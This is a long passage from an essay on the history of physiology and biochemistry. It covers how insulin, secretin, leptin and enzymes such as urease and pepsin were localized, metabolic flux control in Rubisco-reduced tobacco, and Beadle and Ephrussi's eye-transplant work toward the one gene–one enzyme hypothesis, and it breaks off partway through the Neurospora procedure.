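Removing the pancreas sometimes damaged the duodenum, and critics such as the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger thought the operation caused diabetes by injuring nerves next to the pancreas or in the duodenal wall. By 1892, Emmanuel Hédon of Montpellier had evidence against this. He fixed the lower part of a dog's pancreas under the skin of its abdomen, keeping its blood supply, and let the wound heal. When he later removed the rest of the gland, no sugar appeared in the urine. When he then cut out the graft, without operating near the duodenum, severe diabetes set in within hours and lasted until the dog died. Macleod (1925), in *The Physiology of Insulin and Its Source in the Animal Body*, judged that such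 grafts had disproved the nerve theory "once and for all". The grafts also showed that the pancreas prevents diabetes independently of its digestive work, because no juice from the graft could reach the gut.

Claude Bernard's result was negative because tying the ducts destroys mainly the tissue that makes digestive juice, and a small remnant of pancreas is enough to prevent diabetes. The Romanian physiologist Nicolae Paulescu later found that a dog did not become diabetic if more than a tenth of the gland remained.

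### Three decades of failed extracts

Hédon's grafts made it very likely that the pancreas releases something that prevents diabetes, but extracting it took another thirty years. In the early 1890s several physicians, mainly in Britain, gave diabetic patients commercial pancreas extracts by mouth or injection, without useful results. P. Watson Williams treated a 15-year-old boy in Bristol with extracts for about a month, then implanted pieces of sheep pancreas under his skin. The boy died three days later, and the published report warned doctors to "guard against attributing a too important position to the pancreas". *The Current Status of Allogenic Islet Cell Transplantation* says that this failure turned attention away from the pancreas. Macleod recalled that physiologists remained confident in it because of the grafts in dogs. They were right, since the boy's body would have rejected sheep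 tissue regardless of what the pancreas does.

Several of the extracts made after 1900 worked at least partly. *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)* (de Leiva-Hidalgo and de Leiva-Pérez, 2022) describes who made them and why they stopped. Georg Zülzer, a Berlin physician, treated eight patients between 1906 and 1908, including a six-year-old boy with severe diabetes. After each injection the boy ran a fever, 39.2 °C the second time, but the sugar in his urine fell and the ketones (acids that build up when the body burns fat instead of sugar) disappeared. Zülzer then ran out of extract, and the boy died some days after leaving hospital. In 1909 another laboratory confirmed that the extract reduced sugar in the urine but abandoned it because of the fevers, and the manufacturer withdrew its funding.

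Zülzer found a second sponsor and a chemist who made a cleaner extract. The dogs that received it no longer showed the old toxic effects, but many had severe convulsions. Measuring the sugar in a blood sample took two days until 1913, when a quicker method arrived. It showed that the extract caused the convulsions by lowering blood sugar too far, in one dog to 17 milligrams per 100 millilitres, roughly a fifth of normal. In 1914 Zülzer left to serve as an army doctor, and his sponsor, worried about the war and the risk to patients, cancelled the project.

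Other researchers had active extracts but explained the effect in other ways. Ernest Scott suspected that his extract reduced the sugar in dogs' urine by poisoning them. John Murlin and Benjamin Kramer attributed a similar result to a change in the kidneys. These concerns were reasonable, and two researchers ran controls that addressed the first. Israel Kleiner reported in 1919 that an emulsion of pancreas lowered blood sugar in most of 16 diabetic dogs, while an emulsion of salivary gland did nothing. Paulescu, who published his main results in 1921, got no effect from extract of spleen or from salt water. Because his pancreas extract also caused fever, he gave dogs a fever by other means, and their blood sugar did not change. This was better evidence than anything the Toronto researchers had at the time. But Kleiner changed jobs and dropped the subject, and Paulescu stopped his trials in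 patients because of the fevers.

Frederick Banting, a surgeon with almost no research training, believed that earlier extracts had failed because digestive enzymes in the pancreas destroyed the hormone. In 1921 he and Charles Best, a student, tied off dogs' pancreatic ducts in Macleod's laboratory in Toronto and waited for the digestive tissue to degenerate, which they thought took ten weeks. Their extracts lowered blood sugar only partly, and only in some dogs. The wait turned out to be unnecessary because the main protein-digesting enzyme is still inactive in a fresh pancreas, and Banting and Best later got better results from fresh glands.

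They still needed a purer extract. James Collip, a biochemist who joined them in December 1921, found that the active substance stays dissolved in alcohol until the alcohol concentration passes about 90%. Most of the contaminating proteins settle out at lower concentrations, so he could discard them first. Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who weighed 29 kilograms, received both the earlier extract and Collip's purer one at Toronto General Hospital in January 1922.

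| Leonard Thompson, before and after | Banting and Best's extract, 11 January | Collip's extract, 23 January |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar (mg per 100 ml) | 440, then 320 | 520, then 120 |
| Sugar in 24 hours' urine | 92 g, then 84 g | 71 g, then 9 g |
| Ketones in urine | No change | Disappeared |

The first extract, injected on 11 January, also gave him an abscess. The patient, the disease and the organ were the same both times, so the poor first result was due to the extract's chemistry and was not evidence against the pancreas. Six more patients improved in February, though nobody yet knew what insulin was. Flier (2018), in *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty*, notes that identifying it as a protein with a definite structure took almost three more decades, and that no one could measure it in blood until 1959.

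A failed rescue is weak evidence against a localization. An extract works only if the substance survives extraction, reaches the blood in a sufficient dose and arrives without poisons that mask its effect. The experimenter must also be able to measure and recognize the effect. With the pancreas, each of these conditions went unmet at some point, even though the claim about the organ was correct. Extracts would also have failed if the organ were the wrong one, but researchers could tell the difference because living grafts had already worked. When a graft works and an extract does not, the problem is probably in the extraction.

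### From the pancreas to its islets

The pancreas contains scattered clusters of cells, a fraction of a millimetre across, that are not connected to its ducts. Paul Langerhans described them in 1869 and said he did not know what they did. By the 1890s anatomists suspected that these islets, not the digestive tissue around them, prevent diabetes. Tying the ducts seemed to support this, since the islets mostly survive the procedure. But Macleod pointed out that some digestive tissue can also survive for a long time, so Banting and Best's early extracts had not shown which tissue contained the hormone.

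He turned to bony fish such as the sculpin, in which the largest islets sit apart from the rest of the pancreas. Extracts of the islets contained large amounts of insulin. Extracts of the digestive tissue contained little or none, and sometimes raised the blood sugar of the rabbits that received them. The neighbouring tissue was a good control, but other researchers had found that extracts of various tissues could lower blood sugar, even when the tissues came from animals with no pancreas. Perhaps some other organ could take over if the islets were lost.

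Macleod and McCormick therefore removed the main islets from sculpins, keeping each fish out of water for up to 15 minutes. Blood sugar rose, often to ten times the normal level, and stayed high for as long as the fish lived, up to 11 days. Lack of oxygen alone also raises a fish's blood sugar, so they kept other fish out of water for the same time without operating. Their blood sugar usually rose less, and the rise was gone within four days. Macleod concluded that islet tissue is the body's only source of effective insulin. The evidence from fish was incomplete because he had not yet managed to bring the operated fish back to normal with insulin, but this had already been done in dogs and people.

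The description of the function also changed. The French physician Raphaël Lépine thought that the pancreas secretes an enzyme that breaks down sugar in the blood. Macleod found that adding insulin to blood in a flask did not make the sugar disappear faster, but others found that a heart kept alive outside the body took sugar from the surrounding fluid faster when they added insulin. Insulin evidently helps sugar pass from the blood into the tissues. This still explains why a dog without a pancreas has too much sugar in its blood, so the original claim survives.

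### Brown-Séquard's extract

In 1889, the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, aged 72, announced that he had rejuvenated himself by injecting extracts of dog and guinea-pig testes. He reported that he had regained his strength, as confirmed by a dynamometer, that he could again do intellectual work with ease and, above all, that his bowel function had improved. Doctors in Europe and North America used such extracts for decades.

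Cussons, Walsh and colleagues (2002), in *Brown-Séquard revisited*, repeated Brown-Séquard's recipe. They crushed testes from five dogs in water, filtered the liquid and measured its testosterone. A one-millilitre injection would have contained 112 nanograms on average, and at the rate he injected the dog extract, he would have received 186 nanograms a day. A healthy man's testes secrete about 6 milligrams a day, some 30,000 times as much, so he would have needed more than 50 litres of extract daily to match them. The extract contained so little because the testes store very little testosterone, releasing it as they make it, and the hormone hardly dissolves in water. According to McGill University, Brown-Séquard's mixture also included semen and blood from the testicular veins. Cussons and colleagues did not test these or the guinea-pig extract, but it is very unlikely that they made up such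 a large shortfall.

Brown-Séquard knew that expectation might have affected his results. He mentioned that injections of water had done nothing for two other men, while testis extracts had helped three. Five men are too few to show much, and his own case had no comparison. He needed to give the same men testis extract and a similar-looking extract of another tissue at different times, without the men or whoever measured their strength knowing which was which. He also had no equivalent of Berthold's castrated birds, since at 72 he still had his testes and was trying to reverse a decline that might have had many causes.

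Brown-Séquard was right that the testes secrete a hormone, but his recovery was not evidence for it. Practitioners went on to treat a range of diseases with extracts of spleen, liver and spinal cord, and reports of patients feeling better could not show which ideas were sound.

### Secretin and the loop of gut

When acid from the stomach enters the small intestine, the pancreas releases digestive juice. In 1900 Ivan Pavlov, the leading authority on digestion, explained this as a reflex through the central nervous system. Two other physiologists, Wertheimer and Popielski, had shown that the response continues after an experimenter cuts the main nerves or removes the spinal cord. They still thought it was a reflex, but a local one through clusters of nerve cells in the pancreas. William Bayliss and Ernest Starling, of University College London, set out to find the reflex's path.

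Starling's *Mercers' Company Lectures on Recent Advances in the Physiology of Digestion* (1906) describes the experiment, which Grossman's *A Short History of Digestive Endocrinology* dates to 16 January 1902. The two men tied off a loop of the jejunum, the middle stretch of the small intestine, at both ends. They put 25 millilitres of 0.4% hydrochloric acid into it, and the pancreas secreted juice. They then destroyed every nerve connection they could find by cutting the vagus and splanchnic nerves, removing the nerve clusters around the large abdominal vessels, dissecting away the filaments along the loop's own vessels, and dividing the membrane that held the loop in place. Only blood vessels still joined the loop to the rest of the animal. When they put acid into it again, the pancreas secreted juice as before.

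Something other than the acid had to be travelling in the blood, because Wertheimer had already found that acid injected into the blood does not make the pancreas secrete. Bayliss and Starling guessed that cells lining the gut release a substance when acid touches them. They cut out the loop of gut, scraped off its lining, ground the scrapings with dilute acid, filtered the mixture and injected it into a vein. The pancreas secreted more than it had when the acid was in the gut. The injection also made up for a weakness in the first part of the experiment. Nobody can be certain of having cut every nerve fibre in the wall of a blood vessel, but an extract injected into a vein can act on the pancreas without those fibres.

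An injection of ground-up gut might disturb an animal in many ways, and fresh extracts did lower its blood pressure. But an extract made in the same way from the last two feet of the ileum, the final stretch of the small intestine, did not affect the pancreas. Wertheimer had also found that acid placed there produces no pancreatic juice. The substance could therefore be extracted only from the part of the gut where acid makes the pancreas secrete. Bayliss and Starling also separated the extract's two effects by first soaking the lining in hot alcohol, which removed whatever lowered the blood pressure and left the effect on the pancreas intact.

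They called the substance secretin. In 1905 Starling introduced the word "hormone" for such chemical messengers, from a Greek verb meaning to excite or arouse. Pearce, in *Ernest Henry Starling and the birth of English Physiology*, traces the word to a dinner in Cambridge, where a classicist suggested the verb. Chemists did not complete the third step, isolating secretin, until the 1960s, according to *Secretin, its discovery, and the introduction of the hormone concept* (2000).

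Both secretin and the vagus nerve stimulate the pancreas to secrete. Pavlov had reported the nerve's effect, but Starling doubted that the nervous system played any part and dismissed the small effect he saw when he stimulated the vagus. He was wrong about the nerve, but his claims about where secretin is made and what it does have held up.

### Hormones from the brain, the heart and fat

Starling's lectures listed messengers from the adrenal glands, the thyroid and possibly the foetus, and he expected many more. Researchers soon found another in the gut. *Gastrin* recounts that in 1905 John Edkins injected cats with extracts of stomach lining and found that extract from the lower end of the stomach produced far more acid than extract from the upper part. In 1906 Benjamin Moore and colleagues proposed that the gut also sends a signal that makes the pancreas release its antidiabetic secretion.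 The proposal was correct, but they had little success when they gave gut extracts to diabetic patients. *From the Incretin Concept and the Discovery of GLP-1 to Today's Diabetes* explains that researchers could properly confirm the effect only half a century later, once they could measure insulin. They found that sugar taken by mouth releases more insulin than sugar given into a vein, even when blood sugar is identical.

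The pituitary, a small gland under the brain, does secrete the hormones that physiologists had attributed to it, but the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, largely controls their release. Textbooks called the pituitary the master gland because its hormones drive the thyroid, the adrenals and the sex glands. In 1952 Geoffrey Harris and Dora Jacobsohn removed the pituitary from rats and grafted new pituitary tissue beneath the brain. Grafts under the hypothalamus restored the animals' reproductive cycles, while grafts a short distance away under the temporal lobe did not. The hypothalamus controls the pituitary with its own hormones, which reach the gland through tiny blood vessels.

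The heart has been counted among the organs that secrete hormones since 1981, when Adolfo de Bold and colleagues injected rats with an extract of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The rats excreted much more salt and water. Extract of the lower chambers had no comparable effect.

Researchers inferred the existence of leptin, a hormone secreted by fat, before they identified it. Two strains of mice, known as *ob* and *db*, overeat and become severely obese because of inherited mutations. Douglas Coleman surgically joined mice in pairs so that substances in the blood could pass between them. He inferred that *ob* mice lack a blood-borne signal to stop eating, while *db* mice produce the signal but cannot respond to it. Many researchers doubted this, and nobody could purify the signal from blood. In 1994 Jeffrey Friedman's group at Rockefeller University instead identified the *ob* gene,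 and from it the protein it encodes. In 1995 they reported that injections of this protein, leptin, reversed the obesity of *ob* mice. The mutation had eliminated the hormone while leaving the fat tissue in place. People with lipodystrophy provide converse evidence, since they have too little fat and low leptin, and their metabolism improves when they receive leptin.

Leptin treatment worked dramatically in the few people who cannot make the hormone. One child weighed 42 kilograms at the age of three and 32 kilograms at seven, after treatment. Leptin failed in a large trial on ordinary obesity, but this failure was more informative than those of the early pancreas extracts because researchers could measure leptin in the blood, and they found that most obese people already have plenty. The trial therefore counted against the idea that obesity usually comes from a lack of leptin, but not against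 the claim that fat secretes it.

These discoveries refute the belief that only dedicated glands secrete hormones, but they give no reason to doubt that insulin comes from the islets or testosterone from the testes. The first substance to be called a hormone already contradicted that belief, since it came from the lining of the intestine. A hormone can also occur in more than one tissue. Grossman cites reports from 1975 that cells in the gut and pancreas contain a hormone previously known from the hypothalamus, and that the brain contains a peptide resembling gastrin, Edkins's stomach hormone. The body may still rely on one tissue for its supply of a hormone, and finding out which one requires removing that tissue, as Macleod did with his fish.

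## One enzyme for one reaction

An enzyme is a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction and is unchanged by it. Almost all of a cell's chemistry depends on enzymes, and biochemists long assumed that each reaction has its own. Urease, for example, converts urea, a waste product in urine, into ammonium carbonate. Assigning a reaction to one enzyme is a direct localization, but an unusually modest one, because the function is a single chemical step that can't be divided much further.

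A claim of this kind assigns a reaction to a kind of molecule, copies of which may be almost anywhere in a cell. Chemists knew what enzymes did long before they could find one, unlike physiologists, who could see and remove the pancreas before they knew what it did. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar without any living cells. Tiselius said in the 1946 Nobel *Award ceremony speech* that this moved a whole class of vital processes into the chemists' laboratories. But as Phillips and Lattman (2025) point out in *Happy 100th, structural biology*, an "enzyme" was still just a biological preparation that could catalyse a particular reaction. If "urease" means "whatever in this extract breaks down urea", then "urease breaks down urea" is true by definition. To make a claim that could be wrong, someone had to identify the molecule by its other properties and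 then show that it catalysed the reaction.

### Sumner's crystals

James Sumner of Cornell University decided in 1917 to try to isolate an enzyme, though he had little time, money or equipment. Several people told him the attempt was foolish. He chose urease partly because its activity is easy to measure and partly because the jack bean contains about 16 times as much of it as the soybean. In *The chemical nature of enzymes* (1946), his Nobel lecture, Sumner recalled that his laboratory had no ice chest, so he put cylinders of bean extract on the window ledges and prayed for cold weather.

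After years of failed methods, he extracted the bean meal with dilute acetone instead of alcohol and left the liquid overnight in a new ice chest. The next morning, a drop of it under the microscope contained many tiny crystals of a shape he had never seen. They dissolved in water, gave the chemical reactions of a protein and broke down urea. According to *Enzyme Isolated*, a report in the Shannon News (1926), the crystals could convert their own weight of urea every 1.4 seconds at room temperature.

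An inert protein with a trace of the real enzyme stuck to it might also have passed these tests. Sumner had several arguments against this. Judged by their activity, the crystals were 700 to 1,400 times as pure as the starting material, far purer than other methods achieved. At least 40% of the urease in the filtered liquid could come out with the crystals. Dissolving and recrystallizing them made the urease purer still, whereas a contaminant would probably have stayed behind in the liquid. Traces of mercuric chloride or formaldehyde in the bean meal destroyed the urease activity and prevented the crystals from forming. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since a poison can damage two different substances.

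If urease is a protein, an enzyme that digests proteins should destroy it. Trypsin, a digestive enzyme from the pancreas, did not. Sumner replied that trypsin also digests haemoglobin and egg albumin, which everyone accepted as proteins, only with great difficulty, and that it readily digested urease once heat or acid had altered the molecule's structure. The evidence from pepsin, the stomach's protein-digesting enzyme, was clearer. Pepsin works best in strong acid, which ruins urease by itself, but Sumner's group found that in milder acid urease lost its activity as pepsin digested it.

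### Willstätter's objection

The most prominent opponent was Richard Willstätter, a German chemist who had already won a Nobel Prize. He held that enzymes were not proteins, carbohydrates or fats, and that they occurred in extremely low concentrations. His evidence was that his best purified preparations were still active, although chemical tests found no clear sign of protein in them. His students therefore argued that Sumner's protein was only a carrier for the enzyme.

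Activity without protein would have refuted Sumner, but the tests were not sensitive enough to show that protein was absent. According to Herriott's memoir *John Howard Northrop* (1994), Northrop, a chemist at the Rockefeller Institute, suggested that as chemists removed impurities, they often diluted the preparation back to its original level of activity. Better purification therefore left less protein for the test to detect. Weight for weight, urease crystals are about 700 times as active as bean flour, so a solution with the activity of a gram of flour needs only about 1.4 milligrams of crystals. An enzyme can still have an easily measurable effect at concentrations too low for the chemical tests of the time to detect.

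### Pepsin and its activity

Northrop took up the question with pepsin, which he crystallized from a crude commercial preparation. If the protein were only a carrier, some treatment ought to separate it from the active substance. He tried many, measuring activity per milligram of protein before and after each. In *Crystalline Pepsin* (1930), Northrop reported that activity stayed constant through seven successive crystallizations and when he separated the material with salts. Partly destroying the material with heat reduced the activity and the protein together. A later paper in the series, *Crystalline Pepsin VI*, reports the same for ultraviolet light and for radiation from radium.

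Northrop also used solubility to test purity, a method that does not depend on the substance's enzymatic activity. Adding more of a pure solid to a fixed volume of liquid raises the dissolved concentration until the liquid is saturated, after which the concentration stays level. With a mixture, the total concentration can keep rising because one component may still be dissolving after another has reached its limit. Northrop's curves for pepsin, in a range of salt solutions, came close to those of a single pure substance.

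Northrop wrote that pepsin was a protein because, even if the crystals were a mixture, they had to be a mixture of proteins. He did not claim to have proved that they contained only one substance. He was right to be cautious, because in 1939 Herriott and Victor Desreux separated pepsin into active fractions that differed in solubility. The material was therefore not perfectly uniform, but Northrop's conclusion did not depend on its being uniform.

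In 1933 two European laboratories reported that proteins from melon seeds could take up pepsin's activity. One writer took this to mean that pepsin's "active group" had moved to a new carrier, as Willstätter's view predicted. Northrop repeated the experiment and confirmed that the seed crystals picked up some activity. He then dissolved them in dilute acid, where the pepsin digested the seed protein, and crystallized ordinary pepsin from what was left. The whole pepsin molecule had therefore stuck loosely to the melon protein.

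Northrop's colleague Moses Kunitz crystallized trypsin, which allowed a further test because heat damage to trypsin is partly reversible. Northrop found that the loss and return of activity matched the protein's disruption and recovery throughout. If the protein were only a carrier for a separate active substance, that substance would have had to break down and recover at the same rate as the protein.

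Phillips and Lattman say that the idea that enzymes are proteins needed about a decade, ten more papers from Sumner and much work by others to take hold. Willstätter was the last opponent to give way, according to IYCr2014, a site for the International Year of Crystallography. By 1946 chemists had crystallized about thirty enzymes.

Willstätter's picture of a small active group on a large carrier was partly right. Sumner described how Hugo Theorell split a yellow enzyme into a protein and a small coloured molecule, then recombined them. *The structure-based reaction mechanism of urease, a nickel dependent enzyme* recounts that researchers showed in 1975 that urease itself requires nickel. Sumner had thought that enzymes of its type probably worked without any such addition. But the protein is also an essential part of these enzymes, which Willstätter had denied.

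### More than one reaction, more than one enzyme

Sumner's statement in his lecture that "all enzymes are proteins" was too general. In the early 1980s Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman found that some RNA molecules also catalyse reactions, and RNA catalyses the step that joins amino acids together when a cell makes a protein. These discoveries did not change the conclusion that urease is a protein that breaks down urea.

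The phrase "one enzyme for one reaction" combines two claims, that each enzyme catalyses only one reaction and that no other enzyme catalyses that reaction. Both claims have many exceptions.

Biochemists call an enzyme promiscuous if it catalyses reactions besides its main one. Databases already list about 20% of enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli* as catalysing more than one reaction. Gruber, Sévin and colleagues (2026) looked for more such reactions in *Systematic discovery of enzyme promiscuity in Escherichia coli using in vitro metabolomics*. They purified 667 *E. coli* enzymes, put each into an extract containing hundreds of the bacterium's small molecules, and used a mass spectrometer to track which substances rose or fell over 15 minutes. They found unexpected changes with 76 enzymes, or 11%, and 46 of these had previously been considered specific to one reaction.

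The 11% is only a rough figure. Gruber and colleagues set their threshold so that about a third of the changes they detected would be false alarms. The changes that match known reactions are presumably genuine, so the proportion of false alarms among the new ones may be higher. Only 38 of the 667 enzymes showed any activity they were already known to have, so the method probably missed many side reactions too. The most reliable results are the four reactions they confirmed separately. In one of these, CobC, an enzyme that databases assign to the production of vitamin B12, also turned a related molecule into riboflavin (vitamin B2).

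Gruber and colleagues could not measure how fast the new reactions ran, and an enzyme may behave differently inside a cell. *Protein-constrained models pinpoints the role of underground metabolism* notes that side reactions are generally slower than the main one. *Mutations Elevate an Underground Pathway to a Physiologically Relevant Protopathway* explains that they normally have little effect on the organism because natural selection has kept them slow or provided ways to repair the damage. An enzyme with a strong main reaction and a few weak side reactions still has a recognizable function, though a mutation may strengthen a side reaction until it becomes useful. According to *Influence of pathway topology and functional class on the molecular evolution of human metabolic genes*, the oldest, central pathways are rich in specific enzymes, while generalists are common at the edges of metabolism,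 where cells deal with a wide variety of molecules.

Some enzymes also have a function that doesn't involve catalysis. Lactate dehydrogenase, which helps cells process sugar, is also a major structural protein in the lens of the duck eye. A biochemist who purified it from muscle and measured its reaction would have no reason to suspect its role in the lens.

A reaction does not always have only one enzyme. Several enzymes may catalyse it, either because they work in different compartments of a cell or because they come from duplicated genes. The wildflower *Clarkia xantiana*, for example, has two or more genes for an enzyme that interconverts two sugar phosphates. An enzyme that mainly catalyses another reaction may also catalyse this one as a side reaction. Removing one enzyme may then have little visible effect, even if it normally catalyses much of the reaction.

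### The rate of a pathway

Cells usually make a substance in several steps, with each enzyme's product used by the next enzyme. The rate at which material passes through the whole sequence is its flux. Biochemists often also tried to localize control of the flux by looking for the one "regulatory" or "rate-limiting" enzyme. They tended to dismiss enzymes whose reactions run easily in both directions, assuming that cells have far more of them than they need.

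Henrik Kacser and James Burns proposed a different approach in 1973. An experimenter should reduce the amount of one enzyme slightly and compare the proportional change in the flux, J, with the proportional change in the enzyme, e. The ratio is the enzyme's flux control coefficient:

C = (dJ/J) / (de/e)

If 1% less enzyme gives 1% less flux, the coefficient is 1 and the enzyme has full control. If the flux does not change, the coefficient is 0.

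Consider a pathway of three enzymes whose flux is

J = 1 / (1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + 1/e₃)

Each term 1/e acts like a resistance, and the resistances add up. Differentiating the formula gives each enzyme the coefficient C = J/e, which is its share of the total resistance. If the three enzymes have activities of 1, 1 and 4, the total resistance is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the flux is 1/2.25, or about 0.44.

| | Enzyme 1 | Enzyme 2 | Enzyme 3 |
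|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Flux control coefficient | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Fall in flux if activity is halved | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| Fall in flux if activity is cut by 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Fall in flux if the enzyme is deleted | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the three enzymes catalyses only its own step, so the reactions are perfectly localized, but all three share control of the flux. Even an unlimited supply of enzyme 1 would raise the flux by only 80%, because the other two steps would still limit it.

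The coefficients add up to 1, and Kacser and Burns showed that this holds far beyond the example. *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks* explains why. If every reaction has an enzyme and a cell raises the amount of each enzyme by 1%, with outside conditions fixed, every flux rises by 1%. For changes this small, the total effect is the sum of the separate effects, so the coefficients must sum to 1. In a pathway with many enzymes, the average coefficient is therefore small.

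Control is not always widely shared, so the statement in *Control of Spatially Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Cellular Reaction Networks* that there is no rate-limiting enzyme is too strong. The formula above suits reversible reactions, in which a build-up of material slows the steps before it. *Optimal enzyme profiles in unbranched metabolic pathways* notes that if the steps are irreversible, the first enzyme usually has all the control. In the model of how cells burn fat in *The promiscuous enzyme medium-chain 3-keto-acyl-CoA thiolase triggers a vicious cycle*, one enzyme has full control when the supply of fat is low. As the supply rises and the pathway begins to clog, a different enzyme gains the most control.

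### Tobacco with less Rubisco

For years few people could test these ideas in plants, because they had no way to modestly reduce the amount of a chosen enzyme. Stitt (2026), in *Tobacco 'antisense' lines with a stepwise reduction in Rubisco*, recalls a Cambridge lecturer telling students in 1975 that Kacser and Burns were probably right but that nobody could do the experiment. By the late 1980s, geneticists could insert a reversed copy of a gene into tobacco, which partly blocked production of the corresponding enzyme, by an amount that varied from plant to plant.

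Stitt's group studied plants with reduced Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. In moderately bright light with plenty of fertilizer, plants with 35 to 40% less Rubisco photosynthesized only about 7% less, and the group estimated a control coefficient of about 0.15. The plants compensated mainly by activating a larger share of their remaining Rubisco. Photosynthesis fell steeply when Rubisco was below about half the normal amount.

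The coefficient also depended on the conditions. It was 0.58 in plants grown with little nitrogen and 0.86 in a Lisbon greenhouse under very strong light. When the researchers moved plants from bright light to dim light, the coefficient was sometimes negative, meaning that plants with less Rubisco photosynthesized faster, probably because they had put the spare nitrogen into capturing light. Rubisco catalysed the same reaction throughout, but a figure for its control over photosynthesis means little without a description of the plant's surroundings and history.

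Other enzymes in the same pathway contradicted the usual assumptions about which enzymes have control. Phosphoribulokinase had no control over photosynthesis under ordinary growing conditions, although it catalyses an irreversible reaction and responds to many regulatory molecules. Aldolase, which catalyses a readily reversible reaction, had some control.

Studying enzymes in isolation can therefore describe each reaction correctly but the pathway poorly. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that whether this method works depends on whether each reaction obeys the same laws inside the pathway as it does alone, rather than on near-decomposability. He thinks that reactions often may not meet this condition. The tobacco results show that this matters in practice, since a unit of Rubisco did more work when the plant had less of it.

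### What a deletion can show

In the three-enzyme example, deleting any enzyme stops the flux, so deletions show that the pathway needs all three but cannot distinguish an enzyme with 44% of the control from one with 11%. Measuring an enzyme's control requires small reductions, because an enzyme gains control as it becomes scarce. Halving enzyme 3 raises its share of the control from 11% to 20%, and cutting it by 90% raises its share to 56%. Stitt notes that the reduction usually has to be at least 20 to 30% to give reliable measurements, so even a careful estimate is approximate.

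A deletion that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the enzyme may play no part in the pathway or another enzyme may catalyse the same reaction. Measuring the purified enzyme's activity can help distinguish these possibilities, and so can deleting the genes for both enzymes.

Large reductions in an enzyme can also disturb functions far from the reaction it catalyzes. When mice got into the Lisbon greenhouse, they ate only the tobacco plants with the least Rubisco, and none of the mice died. Stitt's colleagues suspected that these plants contained too little nicotine to poison the mice, and later measurements confirmed that their nicotine levels were low. Rubisco does not make nicotine, but a plant that can barely photosynthesize makes very little of it.

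## One gene for one enzyme

Stitt's group reduced one enzyme in living tobacco plants by interfering with one gene. This works because particular genes are responsible for particular enzymes, an idea that few geneticists took seriously before the 1940s. In 1945 the American geneticist George Beadle stated a strong form of the idea, that each gene controls the production of one enzyme and each enzyme depends on one gene. This became known as the one gene–one enzyme hypothesis.

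The hypothesis is a localization claim, although nobody at the time could see a gene. Geneticists knew a gene only through breeding, as something at a fixed place on a chromosome that offspring either inherited or did not. The hypothesis holds that only one gene specifies each enzyme and that this gene has no other function.

### Black urine

The English physician Archibald Garrod studied alkaptonuria, an inherited condition in which urine turns black in air. Beadle's Nobel lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (1958), sets out Garrod's reasoning. The urine blackens because it contains homogentisic acid, which other people break down. Garrod suggested that the condition depends on a single recessive gene, which has a visible effect only in people who inherit it from both parents. He believed that patients lack the enzyme that normally splits the acid's ring of carbon atoms.

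The missing enzyme also gave Garrod a way to study the steps before it. When patients ate the amino acids phenylalanine or tyrosine, the amount of homogentisic acid they excreted rose almost in proportion, so the body evidently makes the acid from them. Biochemists took about fifty years to divide this pathway into six enzyme-catalysed steps and show that a patient's liver lacked the enzyme Garrod had postulated.

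Beadle said that he and the biochemist Edward Tatum had only rediscovered what Garrod had seen. Horowitz (1991), in *Fifty Years Ago*, thinks this is too generous to Garrod, partly because the word "gene" dates only from 1909 and nobody then knew that enzymes were proteins. Lederberg (1990), in *Edward Lawrie Tatum*, adds that Garrod regarded mutations as freaks, comparable to infections or poisonings, and never quite worked out what the normal gene does. The distinction seems fair, because Garrod connected an inherited fault to a missing reaction, but a general claim about genes needed many more cases, and such patients are rare.

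### Transplanted eyes

Beadle came to the question through fruit flies. In Paris in 1935, he and Boris Ephrussi tried to transplant eye buds from one larva into the body cavity of another. A Sorbonne expert on fly development told them their prospects were terrible, but they eventually produced a fly with three eyes.

Geneticists had found 26 genes that affect eye colour in these flies. Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted eyes from all 26 kinds of mutant into normal larvae, and most still developed the mutant colour. Vermilion and cinnabar eyes were the two clear exceptions. They lack a brown pigment and are bright red, but in a normal host they developed the normal colour, so some substance from the host must have reached them.

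To find out whether both mutants lacked the same substance, Beadle and Ephrussi transplanted eyes between them. If they did, neither host could supply it, and the eyes would stay bright red both ways. If the mutants lacked two independent substances, each host could supply what the other's eye needed, and both eyes would become normal. In fact, a vermilion eye became normal in a cinnabar host, but a cinnabar eye stayed bright red in a vermilion host. Beadle and Ephrussi explained this by supposing that the fly makes one substance from the other:

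precursor → v⁺ substance → cn⁺ substance → brown pigment

A vermilion fly cannot make the v⁺ substance, and a cinnabar fly cannot convert it into the cn⁺ substance. A cinnabar host therefore has unused v⁺ substance, which a transplanted vermilion eye can itself turn into pigment. A vermilion host makes neither substance, so it cannot supply the cn⁺ substance that a cinnabar eye needs. Each step was blocked by only one of the 26 genes, which suggested to Beadle that a single gene might be wholly responsible for a particular enzyme.

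Identifying the two substances took about five years. Tatum, who joined Beadle at Stanford in 1937, eventually crystallized the v⁺ substance, but Adolf Butenandt's group in Germany identified it first. They tested known products of the amino acid tryptophan, and one of them, kynurenine, worked. Lederberg thinks that losing to a group that used such an easy method pushed Beadle and Tatum to look for a more convenient organism.

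### Reversing the search

Beadle and Tatum (1941), in *Genetic Control of Biochemical Reactions in Neurospora*, describe two problems with starting from a known inherited trait and looking for its chemical cause. The organism has to survive the mutation, so the trait probably involves a reaction the organism can do without. The trait also has to be visible, and many visible traits are differences in shape, which are likely to result from many reactions. A geneticist who worked this way could easily conclude, as many had, that genes control only superficial traits.

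Beadle and Tatum decided to start from reactions whose products chemists already knew and look for mutants that could not carry them out. According to Horowitz (1990), in *George Wells Beadle*, the idea came to Beadle while listening to Tatum lecture. Microbes share much the same basic chemistry but differ in the nutrients they need. If these differences are genetic, a mutation should be able to create a new need, and the experimenter could tell from the missing nutrient which chemical process had failed.

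They chose the red bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, whose genetics others had already worked out. Tatum found that it could live on salts, sugar and a single vitamin, biotin, which had only recently become available in sufficient quantity. The procedure had seven steps:

1. Irradiate the asexual spores of one strain with X-rays.
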